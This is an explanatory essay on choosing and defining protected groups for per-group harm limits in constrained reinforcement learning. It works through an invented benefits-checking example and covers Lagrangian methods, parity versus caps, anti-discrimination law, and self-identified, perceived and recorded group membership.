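# Defining and identifying protected groups for per-group harm limits

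## How a per-group harm limit works

A per-group harm limit is a constraint that requires an automated decision system to keep the average harm to members of one group at or below a set number while it pursues its main objective. The idea draws on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make better decisions by trial and error, and on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different parts of a population. A group with its own limit is called a listed group. The limit protects people only if the list names the right groups and the system places people in them correctly. Both conditions depend on the meanings of "group", "harm" and "limit", which the mathematics of the constraint defines exactly.

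### Reward, cost and policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the field's central idea as specifying the goal a system should pursue instead of how it should behave. At each step, the system observes a state, meaning the facts of its situation, and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the system receives a number called the reward. A policy, usually written π, assigns each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, J(π).

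The reward is a single number, so a designer who also cares about harm must either include harm in the reward with a fixed weight or measure it separately. In constrained reinforcement learning, harm is measured separately as a cost. Each action produces both a reward and a cost, and the policy must keep the expected cost below a threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces this framework, the constrained Markov decision process, to work by Eitan Altman in 1999.

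### The benefits example

Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, and an automated system chooses which claims a caseworker checks by hand. The state is the claim and any records about the claimant. The reward is the money that checks recover from wrong claims, minus the cost of the caseworker's time. The harm is the number of days of payment lost. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every claimant who is checked loses 50 days of payment, whether or not the claim was sound. Of the claimants, 500 are women and 100 are over 65. Each listed group has a limit of 10 days lost per member on average.

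Although the numbers are invented, the situation is real. Since 2021 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to vet requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a supervised classifier, which learns from past cases and scores requests before payment. Caseworkers review the claims that the model flags, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. DWP's fairness assessment lists slower payment of referred requests as one of the model's effects on claimants. The department paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25. An internal analysis of DWP's fraud detection found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection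 system*. The technology was still in use and still controversial in April 2026, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026).

If the invented system's only limit is an average loss of 10 days across all 1,000 claimants, it can make 200 checks. If past data suggest that errors are more common among older claimants, the most profitable policy might check 74 of the 100 people over 65 and 126 of the other 900. The over-65s would then lose an average of 37 days each, and everyone else an average of 7. The average across all claimants would still be 10 days, so the system would meet its limit.

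Under that limit, a lost day counts the same whoever loses it, so the harm concentrates where checks recover the most money. If nobody else is harmed, a minority that makes up a share p of the population can bear an average harm of d/p while the population average stays at d. For a tenth of the population, that is ten times the limit. Separate limits for the two age groups would still allow 200 checks, but at most 20 could fall on the over-65s and at most 180 on the rest. This protection would cost the difference between what the 54 displaced checks would have recovered and what their replacements recover.

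The constrained problem with per-group limits is therefore:

maximise J(π) subject to J_g(π) ≤ d_g for every listed group g

Here J_g(π) is the average harm to members of group g under policy π, and d_g is that group's limit, which is 10 days in the example.

### Groups as membership functions

The subscript g stands for a group, which Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, define as a membership function that equals 1 at every state in the group and 0 at every other state. For the over-65s, g(s) = 1 when the claim in state s comes from someone over 65. The definition doesn't specify how membership is determined. The value of g(s) could come from a birth certificate, a tick on a form or another model's prediction, and the optimiser treats all of them alike.

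Groups partition the population when every person belongs to exactly one of them, as with age bands. If each group in a partition meets a 10-day limit, the whole population meets it too, because the population average is a weighted average of the group averages. Overlapping groups, such as "women" and "over 65", do not guarantee this. A 70-year-old woman counts towards both limits. Neither limit covers a 40-year-old man, so an optimiser can lower the averages for both groups by moving checks onto people like him.

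The definition of J_g also contains a choice between harm per member and total harm. Total harm adds up the cost at every state where g(s) = 1. Harm per member divides that sum by the number of members, n_g:

J_g(π) = (expected sum of g(s) × c(s, a)) / n_g

where c(s, a) is the number of days lost when the system takes action a in state s. A cap on total harm is loose for small groups and tight for large ones. With a ceiling of 5,000 days per group, the system could check every single claimant over 65, while the other 900 people could lose no more than about 5.6 days each.

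Eaton and colleagues set a floor under each group's total reward instead of a cap on its total harm. In their experiment, a learner moved around a network whose points belonged to different groups, and each group had to collect a minimum reward. One point was the only member of its group, so the learner had to visit it unusually often to reach the floor. A floor on total reward therefore favours the members of a small group, unlike a cap on total harm, which neglects them. Limits on harm per member avoid both distortions.

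### The Lagrangian method

For a small problem whose probabilities are all known, linear programming finds the best constrained policy directly. Larger problems need something that works with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the usual choice is the Lagrangian method. It replaces each hard limit with a price. Every listed group gets a multiplier λ_g ≥ 0, and the constrained problem becomes the single expression

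L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ_g λ_g (J_g(π) − d_g)

in which each unit by which group g exceeds its limit costs λ_g units of reward. The method then alternates between the policy and the prices:

1. Start with every multiplier at zero.
2. Hold the multipliers fixed and train the policy on a penalised reward, r(s, a) − Σ_g λ_g g(s) c(s, a) / n_g.
3. Run the policy and measure each group's average harm.
4. Change each multiplier in proportion to the excess, λ_g ← max(0, λ_g + α(J_g(π) − d_g)), where α is a step size, and go back to step 2.

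In the benefits example, suppose the first policy checks 74 of the 100 over-65s. The group then loses an average of 37 days per person, 27 over the limit, and with α set at £20 its multiplier rises from 0 to £540. One day lost by one person raises the group average by a hundredth of a day, so it now adds a penalty of £5.40, and a 50-day check adds £270. The system stops checking older claimants from whom it expects to recover less than that. If 50 checks remain, the average is 25 days, the multiplier rises to £840 and the penalty per check rises to £420. The penalty keeps rising until only about 20 checks are worth making. If the average drops below 10 days, the penalty falls again. Checking a woman over 65 adds the penalties for both women and over-65s.

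The multipliers also give an upper bound on the reward achievable within the limits. Staying under a limit adds to L, so a policy that respects all the limits scores at least as high under L as its actual reward. For any set of multipliers, the highest attainable L is therefore at least the best reward that the limits permit. The lowest of these upper bounds, over all possible multipliers, is the tightest, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the true optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proved that this gap is zero for a general class of policies. Neural networks can represent only some policies, but the result still holds approximately if the network is rich enough. It does not guarantee that training will find the solution.

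The method has changed little since. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the same rule for the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each constraint a multiplier when training language models on human feedback.

### What "on average" allows

Some limits call for a random policy. If the claims of all 100 over-65s look identical to the system, each with an expected recovery of £300, a policy without randomness must check all of them, for an average of 50 days, or none. Checking each with probability one in five gives an average of exactly 10 days. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under several constraints may have to be random for this reason. However, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential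 decisions*, warn that giving different outcomes to people with similar features could breach European non-discrimination law.

The Lagrangian method may not even find the lottery. These claims are identical, so each check is worth making only while its price is below £300, which is when the multiplier is below £600. If the multiplier starts at £500, the system checks everyone over 65. The multiplier then jumps to £1,300, and the system checks none of them for four rounds, until the multiplier falls back below £600 and it checks them all again. Older claimants lose an average of 10 days over five rounds of claims, but every older claimant in the round with checks loses 50.

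Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this is a general feature of the method. In their example, an agent must spend a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible elsewhere, and no fixed weighting of the rewards teaches it to do so. They proved that a system that keeps updating its multipliers while it runs will satisfy its constraints over the long run, but that nobody can safely stop the updates and deploy the current policy. An auditor who tests one frozen version of the benefits system may therefore learn little about whether the system meets the limit.

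Swings also occur in less contrived settings. *CSPO* (2026) explains that the multiplier responds late because it accumulates past violations. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report oscillations and frequent violations under the classical method. They cut violations by up to 74% with a correction borrowed from control engineering. Eaton and colleagues, whose method produces a mixture of policies, instead propose penalising each policy for its violations and giving no credit for staying below the limit, so that a harmless policy cannot offset a harmful one.

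### Caps and parity

Most work on group fairness constrains the gap between groups, not the level of harm. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) is an early formulation of group constraints for systems that learn by trial and error. Its parity constraint requires the average returns of any two groups to differ by at most a margin ε. Each person has one observed attribute that stays fixed, so the groups partition the population. The constraint is meant to hold even while the system is still learning. This is demanding, and the guarantee relies on starting from an acceptably fair policy.

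Parity and caps can give opposite results. Checking 74% of all claimants would give every age group an average harm of 37 days, which satisfies parity perfectly but breaks every 10-day cap. Averages of 2 days for one group and 10 for another satisfy the caps but differ by 8 days. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint can penalise the better-off group. In their grid-world illustration, one group moves reliably and the other is randomly pushed off course. The fair policy sends the reliable movers on a slightly longer route so that both groups take a similar time.

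Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, with no gain to the other, is called levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness methods routinely level down, seldom with any justification. Their alternative, the "minimum rate constraint", caps harm to each group at a given level, so it is effectively a per-group harm limit. Eaton and colleagues add a mathematical argument for attending to levels rather than gaps. A policy that maximizes the worst-off group's reward leaves no group below what it would get under any equal division, because an equal division is one of the options.

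Parity can still be justified where relative position matters. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be right when it removes an entrenched advantage in competition for something scarce, or when it serves as a temporary protest. Benton County, Oregon, for example, suspended all marriage licences until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. But a claimant who goes 37 days without benefit payments is no better off because others do too. A cap is better for harms of this kind, though someone has to justify setting it at 10.

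### Extensions since 2023

Eaton and colleagues replaced partitions with overlapping groups, and parity with a minimum for each group. Their algorithms can handle very large numbers of groups. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extended parity to several tasks, so that a system must be fair at each one.

A system may be unable to measure the gap it is supposed to limit. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a gap of zero among accepted applicants does not imply a gap of zero among all applicants. One common measure is the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan. Among accepted applicants, that share is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero. Their method predicts the missing outcomes and adds a safety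 margin by limiting the measured gap and the bias from prediction to half the tolerance each.

The benefits system can measure harm more easily, because it can count the days that every claimant loses. It has less information about the reward. It gets no data on whether unchecked claims were wrong, so its estimate that older claimants are worth checking rests on the checks it has already made. Lee and colleagues add that such uncertainty tends to be greatest for groups with little data. A harm limit does not correct a wrong estimate, but it caps the harm that a listed group can suffer from one.

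## Reasons for giving a group its own limit

Listing a group can increase the harm to people outside it. In the benefits example, the separate age limits move 54 checks onto the other 900 claimants and raise their average loss from 7 days to 10. A designer who lists the over-65s should therefore give those 900 people a reason. The usual reasons are based on law, social standing, history, vulnerability, measured harm or the wishes of the group's members, and they do not all support listing the same groups.

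### Legal lists

The simplest reason to give a group its own limit is that the law already protects it. Legislatures have debated which characteristics need protection, and their decisions have more legitimacy than a software team's. The system's operator must also obey those decisions. A designer who accepts both points can start with the characteristics listed in the statute.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This list is closed, so only Congress can add to it, although courts can read the existing words broadly. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. Other federal statutes cover disability, genetic information, and age for people 40 or older. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects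 nine characteristics in one closed list: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation.

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list of protected grounds. It bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age or sexual orientation. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty, has a similar list that ends with "other status", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

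The open list applies more narrowly than its wording suggests. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's more detailed employment laws have closed lists. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Karsten Kaltoft, a Danish childminder who claimed to have lost a job because of obesity. The court found no general ban on obesity discrimination in EU employment law, so Kaltoft could win only if the obesity amounted to a disability, which was on the list.

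The main difficulty with copying a statute is that it lists characteristics rather than groups. "Sex" covers men as well as women, and "age" covers every age, so a designer cannot get a cutoff such as 65 from the Equality Act. Coverage also depends on the activity, which the Act's nine headings do not show. Two of the disparities that DWP found were by nationality and marital status. The Act treats nationality as part of race, but its rules on services and public functions leave out marriage and civil partnership.

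A defender of the legal ground can reply that the statute sets a minimum, and that designers may divide its groups further or add new ones. That is reasonable, but those changes then need a justification other than the statute.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without adequate justification. A harm limit is closer to disparate impact because both concern effects.

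The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

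Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate-impact doctrine since 23 April 2025, when President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order directing them to give its enforcement a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, closed its pending disparate-impact charges in September 2025, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains. The Justice, Transportation and Education departments also dropped disparate-impact rules. On 7 August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission announced it would bring no more disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact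 and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). A proposal to remove disparate impact from federal housing rules was still pending that month.

The fullest legal argument for the retreat is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department gave the EEOC on 9 June. It argues that nearly every hiring rule affects some protected group more than another, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to take race into account. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, had itself discriminated by discarding a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. It also declares the EEOC's 1978 hiring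 guidelines unconstitutional. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The doctrine has nevertheless survived. The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, as the National Law Review points out. Private plaintiffs and many state agencies can still sue. New Jersey and New York adopted their own disparate-impact rules in late 2025, and Illinois will apply one to employers from 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* (2026). In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, as the fair-housing group NFHA (2026) reported.

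In the United States, the law may now be a reason against a group limit as well as for one. The Lagrangian method adds a penalty to a decision based on the person's group, so it can treat two otherwise identical people differently. If the groups are races, that looks like disparate treatment. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even race-neutral changes as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. Measuring harm by group is legally safer than limiting it by group. Husch Blackwell advises companies to keep testing outcomes, partly to find intentional discrimination and features that stand in for race.

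### Social salience

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the groups on legal lists are all socially salient, meaning that membership is "important to the structure of social interactions" in many settings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, race, religion and gender are socially salient in any modern society, but musical or culinary taste normally is not.

A group's salience is a reason to give it its own limit because harms accumulate. If people respond to a characteristic almost everywhere, those who have it may face the same obstacle at work, at the bank and at the benefits office. A loss that would be tolerable once is worse when the same people suffer it repeatedly. A limit in one system can restrict how much that system adds to these losses, though it cannot undo the losses caused elsewhere.

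On the philosophy podcast Elucidations, Nethanel Lipshitz rejects the requirement that discrimination involve a socially salient group. Suppose a shopkeeper throws out a customer because of their hat. On the standard definition, this is not discrimination, since people in disliked hats are not a salient group. Lipshitz thinks the unequal treatment is enough to make it both discriminatory and wrong, whatever the customer's social group.

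Lipshitz may well be right about the wrong done to the customer, but salience can still guide the choice of limits. The customer can go to the shop next door, but someone turned away because of race is more likely to be refused there too. A designer who can set only a few limits has reason to start with people whose losses are likely to recur. Salience can also change. If every lender and employer bought the same score, and that score marked down dog owners, owning a dog would start to matter in many settings.

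### Past injustice

The moral version of the argument from history is that those who wronged a group owe its members repair, including a guarantee against further concentrated harm. The practical version is that the records a system learns from reflect past wrongs, so the system will repeat them unless something stops it.

*Griggs* illustrates the practical version. The Supreme Court observed that Black workers in North Carolina had received an inferior education in segregated schools. A diploma requirement therefore carried the effects of segregation into hiring, whatever the company intended. Similarly, if caseworkers in the invented benefits system used to check older claimants more often, they would have found more of those claimants' errors, and a model trained on the results could overestimate how often older people make mistakes.

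One objection is that groups are a crude way to make up for historical injustice. A recent immigrant may share a race with the victims of an old injustice without having inherited any loss from it, and someone outside the group may have inherited a large loss. It is also unclear why a new company should have to make up for what others did.

That objection weakens the moral version far more than the practical one. A department that singled out older claimants should make amends to them, but a lender founded last year may have no such obligation. If the lender trains its model on old records, though, it can reproduce an injustice it is not to blame for. Past injustice is then a reason to suspect the data, but only while the data remain distorted.

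### Vulnerability

The same loss can harm some people much more than others. Fifty days without payment may inconvenience a claimant with savings but cause another to lose their home. If a limit is meant to prevent serious damage, the people whom a particular loss would hurt most have a claim to their own limit, and perhaps to a stricter one. For a related reason, the EU's AI Act prohibits systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation.

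An economist might object that the designer should measure the harm from lost days instead of the number of days. If a lost day hurts poor claimants three times as much as others, the system should give it three times the weight, and the designer doesn't need a list of protected groups.

Better measurement helps, but it does not stop harm from concentrating in one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claimants have no savings, and the system counts each day they lose as three. A check on one of them, who loses 50 days, then counts as 150. A limit of 10 counted days per person across the population allows 10,000 in total, so the system could still make 66 checks, all on those 100 people, who would lose an average of 33 actual days each. Weighting means that harm to these people uses up more of the population limit, but a separate group limit is needed to restrict how much of the allowed harm can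 fall on them.

### Measured harm

A designer could choose groups by looking at who loses most, without relying on theory. The limits exist to stop harm from concentrating, and where it concentrates is a factual question. On this view, the over-65s need a limit simply because they lose far more days than everyone else.

However, high harm is sometimes justified. People who file false claims ought to face more checks than people who file sound ones, and they might come first in a simple ranking of harm. A designer can partly answer this objection by counting only the days lost by people whose claims turn out to be sound. This removes fraudsters from the ranking but keeps any group whose members repeatedly lose payments they were entitled to.

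Chance can also make a group look targeted. If the system picks 200 of the 1,000 claimants by lottery, and an analyst then sorts the population at random into 100 groups of ten, on average about three groups will contain five or more people who were picked. Members of those groups lose at least 25 days each on average, even though the lottery did not target them. These groups will probably look ordinary in the next round, while a group that the system does target will probably stand out again. The analyst should therefore confirm any finding on new data before listing a group. The analyst should also keep checking for new targets afterwards, because a system that faces a limit for the over-65s may turn to people aged 60 to 64.

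### Requests from members

People often know best how a decision hurts them, and being in a listed group can have drawbacks, such as having to disclose something private, so the members' wishes should probably count. People with criminal records, for example, have campaigned for protection in hiring. In the early 2000s, All of Us or None, an American organisation of former prisoners, began the "ban the box" campaign to remove questions about convictions from job application forms.

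Giving limits to groups that request them favours organised groups. Almost any group has a reason to ask, because a limit benefits its members and leaves other people worse off, but the people least able to ask may need a limit most. An organisation's leaders may also want something that many of its members do not.

Montgomery County, Maryland, changed its admissions policy for four selective middle schools to take account of poverty at pupils' existing schools, and the share of Asian American students fell. A parents' association sued in 2020, arguing that the policy was designed to disadvantage those students. The courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students were still not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on 19 October 2026, according to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026).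 It will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a neutral policy intentionally discriminates against it.

The parents and the courts disagreed about whether the group had suffered the kind of harm that counts, and a group's request for a limit cannot settle that question. The request is better treated as a reason to investigate than as sufficient grounds for a limit. A group's refusal of a limit also deserves weight, especially where the limit would require a register of the group's members.

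### Four hard cases

These reasons can be tested against four cases: left-handed people, dog owners whom an algorithm has grouped together, people with criminal records, and a random set of unlucky people.

| Ground | Left-handed people | Dog owners | People with criminal records | Random unlucky people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in law | No | No | Not in Title VII or the Equality Act | No |
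| Socially salient | Barely | No | Yes | No |
| Past injustice | Yes, in schools | No | For some | No |
| Vulnerable to this harm | With some tools | If they cannot see why they lose | Often | No |
| Worst affected | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Yes, by chance |
| Have asked | Rarely | Unlikely to know they are a group | Yes | Only afterwards |

A group can need its own limit in one system and not in another, which a general list of protected characteristics cannot express. For example, schools in many countries forced left-handed children to write with their right hands well into the twentieth century, but that injustice has little bearing on a system that doesn't process handwriting. If the benefits office used a signature checker trained mostly on right-handed writers' signatures, however, the checker might flag left-handed claimants too often,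 and they would need a limit for that tool.

Sandra Wachter's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* calls dog owners an example of an algorithmic group. Software creates these groups from correlations, and some make no sense to humans, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2023), which also mentions "sad teens". The Oxford Internet Institute's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes* says a group can be defined by something as slight as how people scroll or which browser they use. Wachter finds that the law protects these groups only if they map onto a group it already covers, which rarely happens. Most dog owners would not qualify, though guide-dog owners might through disability.

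Wachter's theory is that algorithmic groups can work like characteristics a person cannot change. Dog owners could give up their dogs, but they do not know that owning one lowered their score with a lender, and by the time anyone finds out, the model may be using something else. This is a good argument for protection, but it applies to every predictive model, because they all sort people by features those people cannot see. Banning such sorting would ban prediction. A harm limit is less restrictive because it lets the lender use dog ownership as long as the average harm to dog owners stays below the limit. To apply the limit, someone must first notice that dog owners are being harmed, which may require statistical methods that search for harmed groups.

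People with criminal records meet most of the grounds for a separate limit, but not the legal one. In the United States, they had some indirect protection because excluding them can have a disparate impact by race. The EEOC issued guidance on this in 2012 and voted to rescind it on 28 October 2026, though it said employers need not abandon lawful practices they had adopted in response. Europe's open list has helped at least one person with a conviction. Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, was convicted for refusing to wear a military uniform for religious reasons, and Greece later barred him from becoming a chartered accountant because of the conviction. In 2000 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece should have treated his conviction differently from others.

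A limit for people with criminal records can stop the system from treating every record as a reason for another check, while leaving room for relevant convictions. The usual argument against listing this group is that its members are responsible for their convictions, which may also be relevant. A conviction for benefit fraud is a fair reason to look closely at a benefits claim, but a shoplifting conviction from twenty years ago is a poor one, and neither means that the claimant can manage without money for 50 days.

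The random set has the weakest claim to its own limit, even though its members may suffer most. If the system checks 200 people by lottery, those 200 lose 50 days each. Nobody could have listed them beforehand, and a 10-day limit for "the people who get checked" would forbid all checks. They can fairly demand only that their chances of being checked were no worse than anyone else's, and that demand concerns each person's risk, regardless of group.

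### Groups or persons

One objection to group limits is that individuals are the ones who go without payment, and a group average can hide what happens to them. Title VII protects "any individual". In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black employees failed a written promotion test at a much higher rate than white employees. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones and argued that this cured the problem. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the success of other members of the group did not compensate those whom the test had excluded.

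A harm limit has the same weakness as Connecticut's defence. If the system checks 20 of the 100 over-65s, it meets the 10-day limit exactly, even if it picks the same 20 every year. The other 80 lose nothing, which brings the group's average down to the limit.

One way to close this gap is to add more groups. Suppose the designer keeps going until every possible subset of the population has the same limit, d. Let h_i be the expected harm to person i, meaning the average over the chances the system creates. For every non-empty subset S, the average must satisfy

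(1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} h_i ≤ d

A population of n people has 2^n − 1 non-empty subsets, which is more than 10^301 for 1,000 claimants. For a subset {i} containing only one person, the formula reduces to h_i ≤ d, so each person has an individual limit. Conversely, if nobody's expected harm exceeds d, no subset's average can exceed it either. Limiting every subset is therefore equivalent to setting one limit for each of the 1,000 claimants.

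In the benefits example, a person who is checked loses 50 days, so a 10-day limit on expected loss means that nobody may face more than a one-in-five chance of a check. This rules out picking the same 20 people every time, but it also leaves the system little choice about whom to check. To make all 200 checks, it must give every claimant a one-in-five chance, which is a plain lottery. If only 600 claims are worth checking, it can limit its checks to those, but it will make only 120 on average. If the limit applied to actual loss instead, the system could not check anyone.

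One compromise is to set harm limits only for subsets that contain at least a tenth of the population, which is equivalent to limiting the average harm among the worst-affected tenth. Another is to define groups only by recorded facts. The smallest groups then consist of people with identical records, so there is one limit per distinct record instead of one per person.

Group limits are still useful when each person has a limit, because expected harm is an estimate that can be wrong for a whole group. The system can control each claimant's chance of a check, but it has to estimate how long a check will leave that claimant without payment. Suppose it estimates 50 days for everyone, but older people take longer to find their documents and actually wait 80 days on average. If their chance of a check is one in five, their expected wait is 16 days, not the 10 the system calculates. One claimant's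 long wait could be bad luck, so the error becomes visible only when someone averages the waits of many older claimants, which requires knowing who the older claimants are.

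## What it means to belong to a group

Whether someone belongs to a group defined by race, religion, disability or many other characteristics depends on who classifies them, whereas a date of birth settles whether they are over 65. People may identify themselves one way, be seen differently by strangers, and be recorded in a third way in official files. Which of these classifications a harm limit uses can determine whether it covers the people who are harmed.

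### Self-identified, perceived and recorded membership

Suppose an American tenant, Leila, has parents from Lebanon. She calls herself Middle Eastern, but landlords who meet her usually think she is Latina, and her employer's file lists her as white because federal categories long classified people of Middle Eastern origin that way. If landlords reject applicants they think are Latina, Leila loses apartments for that reason. Her losses are counted under the right group only if the harm limit is based on perceived membership.

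Real data contain many such disagreements. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) cites health research in which people's own answers about their race differ from their medical records, interviewers' classifications or death certificates. Police records are inconsistent too, because some forces ask people their race, some copy state records and some rely on an officer's judgement. The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared its scores for Black and white defendants using records from Broward County, Florida. One of the journalists later told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people by race.

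A designer can choose between the three kinds of membership by asking how the harm arises. A host or landlord who discriminates by race reacts to the race they perceive, so Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures perceived race (Basu, Berman and colleagues, *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, 2022). An outside partner assigns a race to each guest's photo and first name, and Airbnb compares how the groups fare. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* reports that in 2021, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book and guests perceived as white in 94.1%. By 2023 the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%. If the harm is a failed booking, its rate for guests perceived as Black fell from 8.6% to 5.2%. Only guests perceived as white would have met a 6% cap in 2021, but every group would have met it in 2023.

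Even here, the label is only loosely related to how the harm happens. Airbnb now shows hosts a guest's photo only after the booking is confirmed, so the partner judges race using information the host doesn't have when deciding whether to accept the guest. Reviews may explain part of the remaining gap. Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews, and that guests with reviews were more likely to get a booking. A host who prefers guests with reviews can therefore disadvantage Black guests without knowing anyone's race.

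Lighthouse as it stands could not enforce a harm limit, because its privacy design stops Airbnb from linking a perceived race to a particular guest. The company can measure each group's average, but the Lagrangian method also requires identifying which individual decisions to penalise.

If the benefits office writes only in English, its letters harm people who cannot read English, whatever their perceived race. A limit based on perceived race would include fluent English speakers who look foreign to some people and leave out a white Ukrainian refugee who speaks little English. Country of residence is also an imperfect substitute for language. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, give language spoken at home and country of residence as an example of two groupings that are related but distinct.

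For other harms, the limit should use self-identified or recorded membership. An office that hears all its appeals on Saturdays harms observant Jews, including those whom nobody else recognises as Jewish. If a computer suspends payments to everyone whose file lists a certain nationality, people whose files are wrong lose their payments too, so the limit should use the nationality on file.

Perceived membership sometimes needs finer distinctions. Hanna and colleagues separate race judged from appearance, which suits research on racial profiling, from race judged through interaction, which suits research on housing and workplace discrimination. For example, a landlord on the telephone can judge race from an accent and a surname without seeing the person. One membership function may not be enough for a system that harms people in several ways, and Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more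 than one measure of race if possible.

Some people will object to any label that overrides what they call themselves. That is a good reason not to print a perceived race on someone's file, but a weaker reason not to use one to measure discrimination, because the label then describes how others treat Leila rather than who she is.

### Race and sex as social relations

Each of these measures treats race as a fact about one person. Hanna and colleagues argue that race is a product of institutions and of relations between people, and that fairness methods leave this out when they record race as a fixed attribute. They also object that equalising a statistic across groups treats the groups as interchangeable, although each has its own history and disadvantages.

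Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) develop the argument in the case of sex in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. Many fairness methods use causal diagrams, in which arrows lead from sex to consequences such as a person's career plans. These diagrams rest on the assumption that a researcher can change one arrow without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann test this assumption on Catholicism. Sunday Mass and the pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of a separate property of being Catholic. If every Catholic switched to Saturday services at a synagogue, the diagram would still show "Catholic" as the same category.

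Unlike sex, having attached earlobes is not socially salient. It would become a category like sex only if society treated people differently because of it in many areas of life, for example by steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did most to develop causal diagrams, would hold the department constant and look for a direct effect of sex. They reply that where mathematics counts as a male subject, the choice of department is part of what it means to be a man or a woman, so holding it constant does not isolate "sex on its own".

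A harm limit counts all the harm that a group's members suffer, so its designer does not have to isolate the effect of sex. Berkeley rejected 65% of women and 56% of men. A 60% cap on each group's rejection rate would have protected the women, but a designer who first adjusted for department would have found nothing to limit. The adjusted figures are still useful for choosing a remedy, because they suggest that adding places in the departments women chose would have helped more than making admissions committees fairer.

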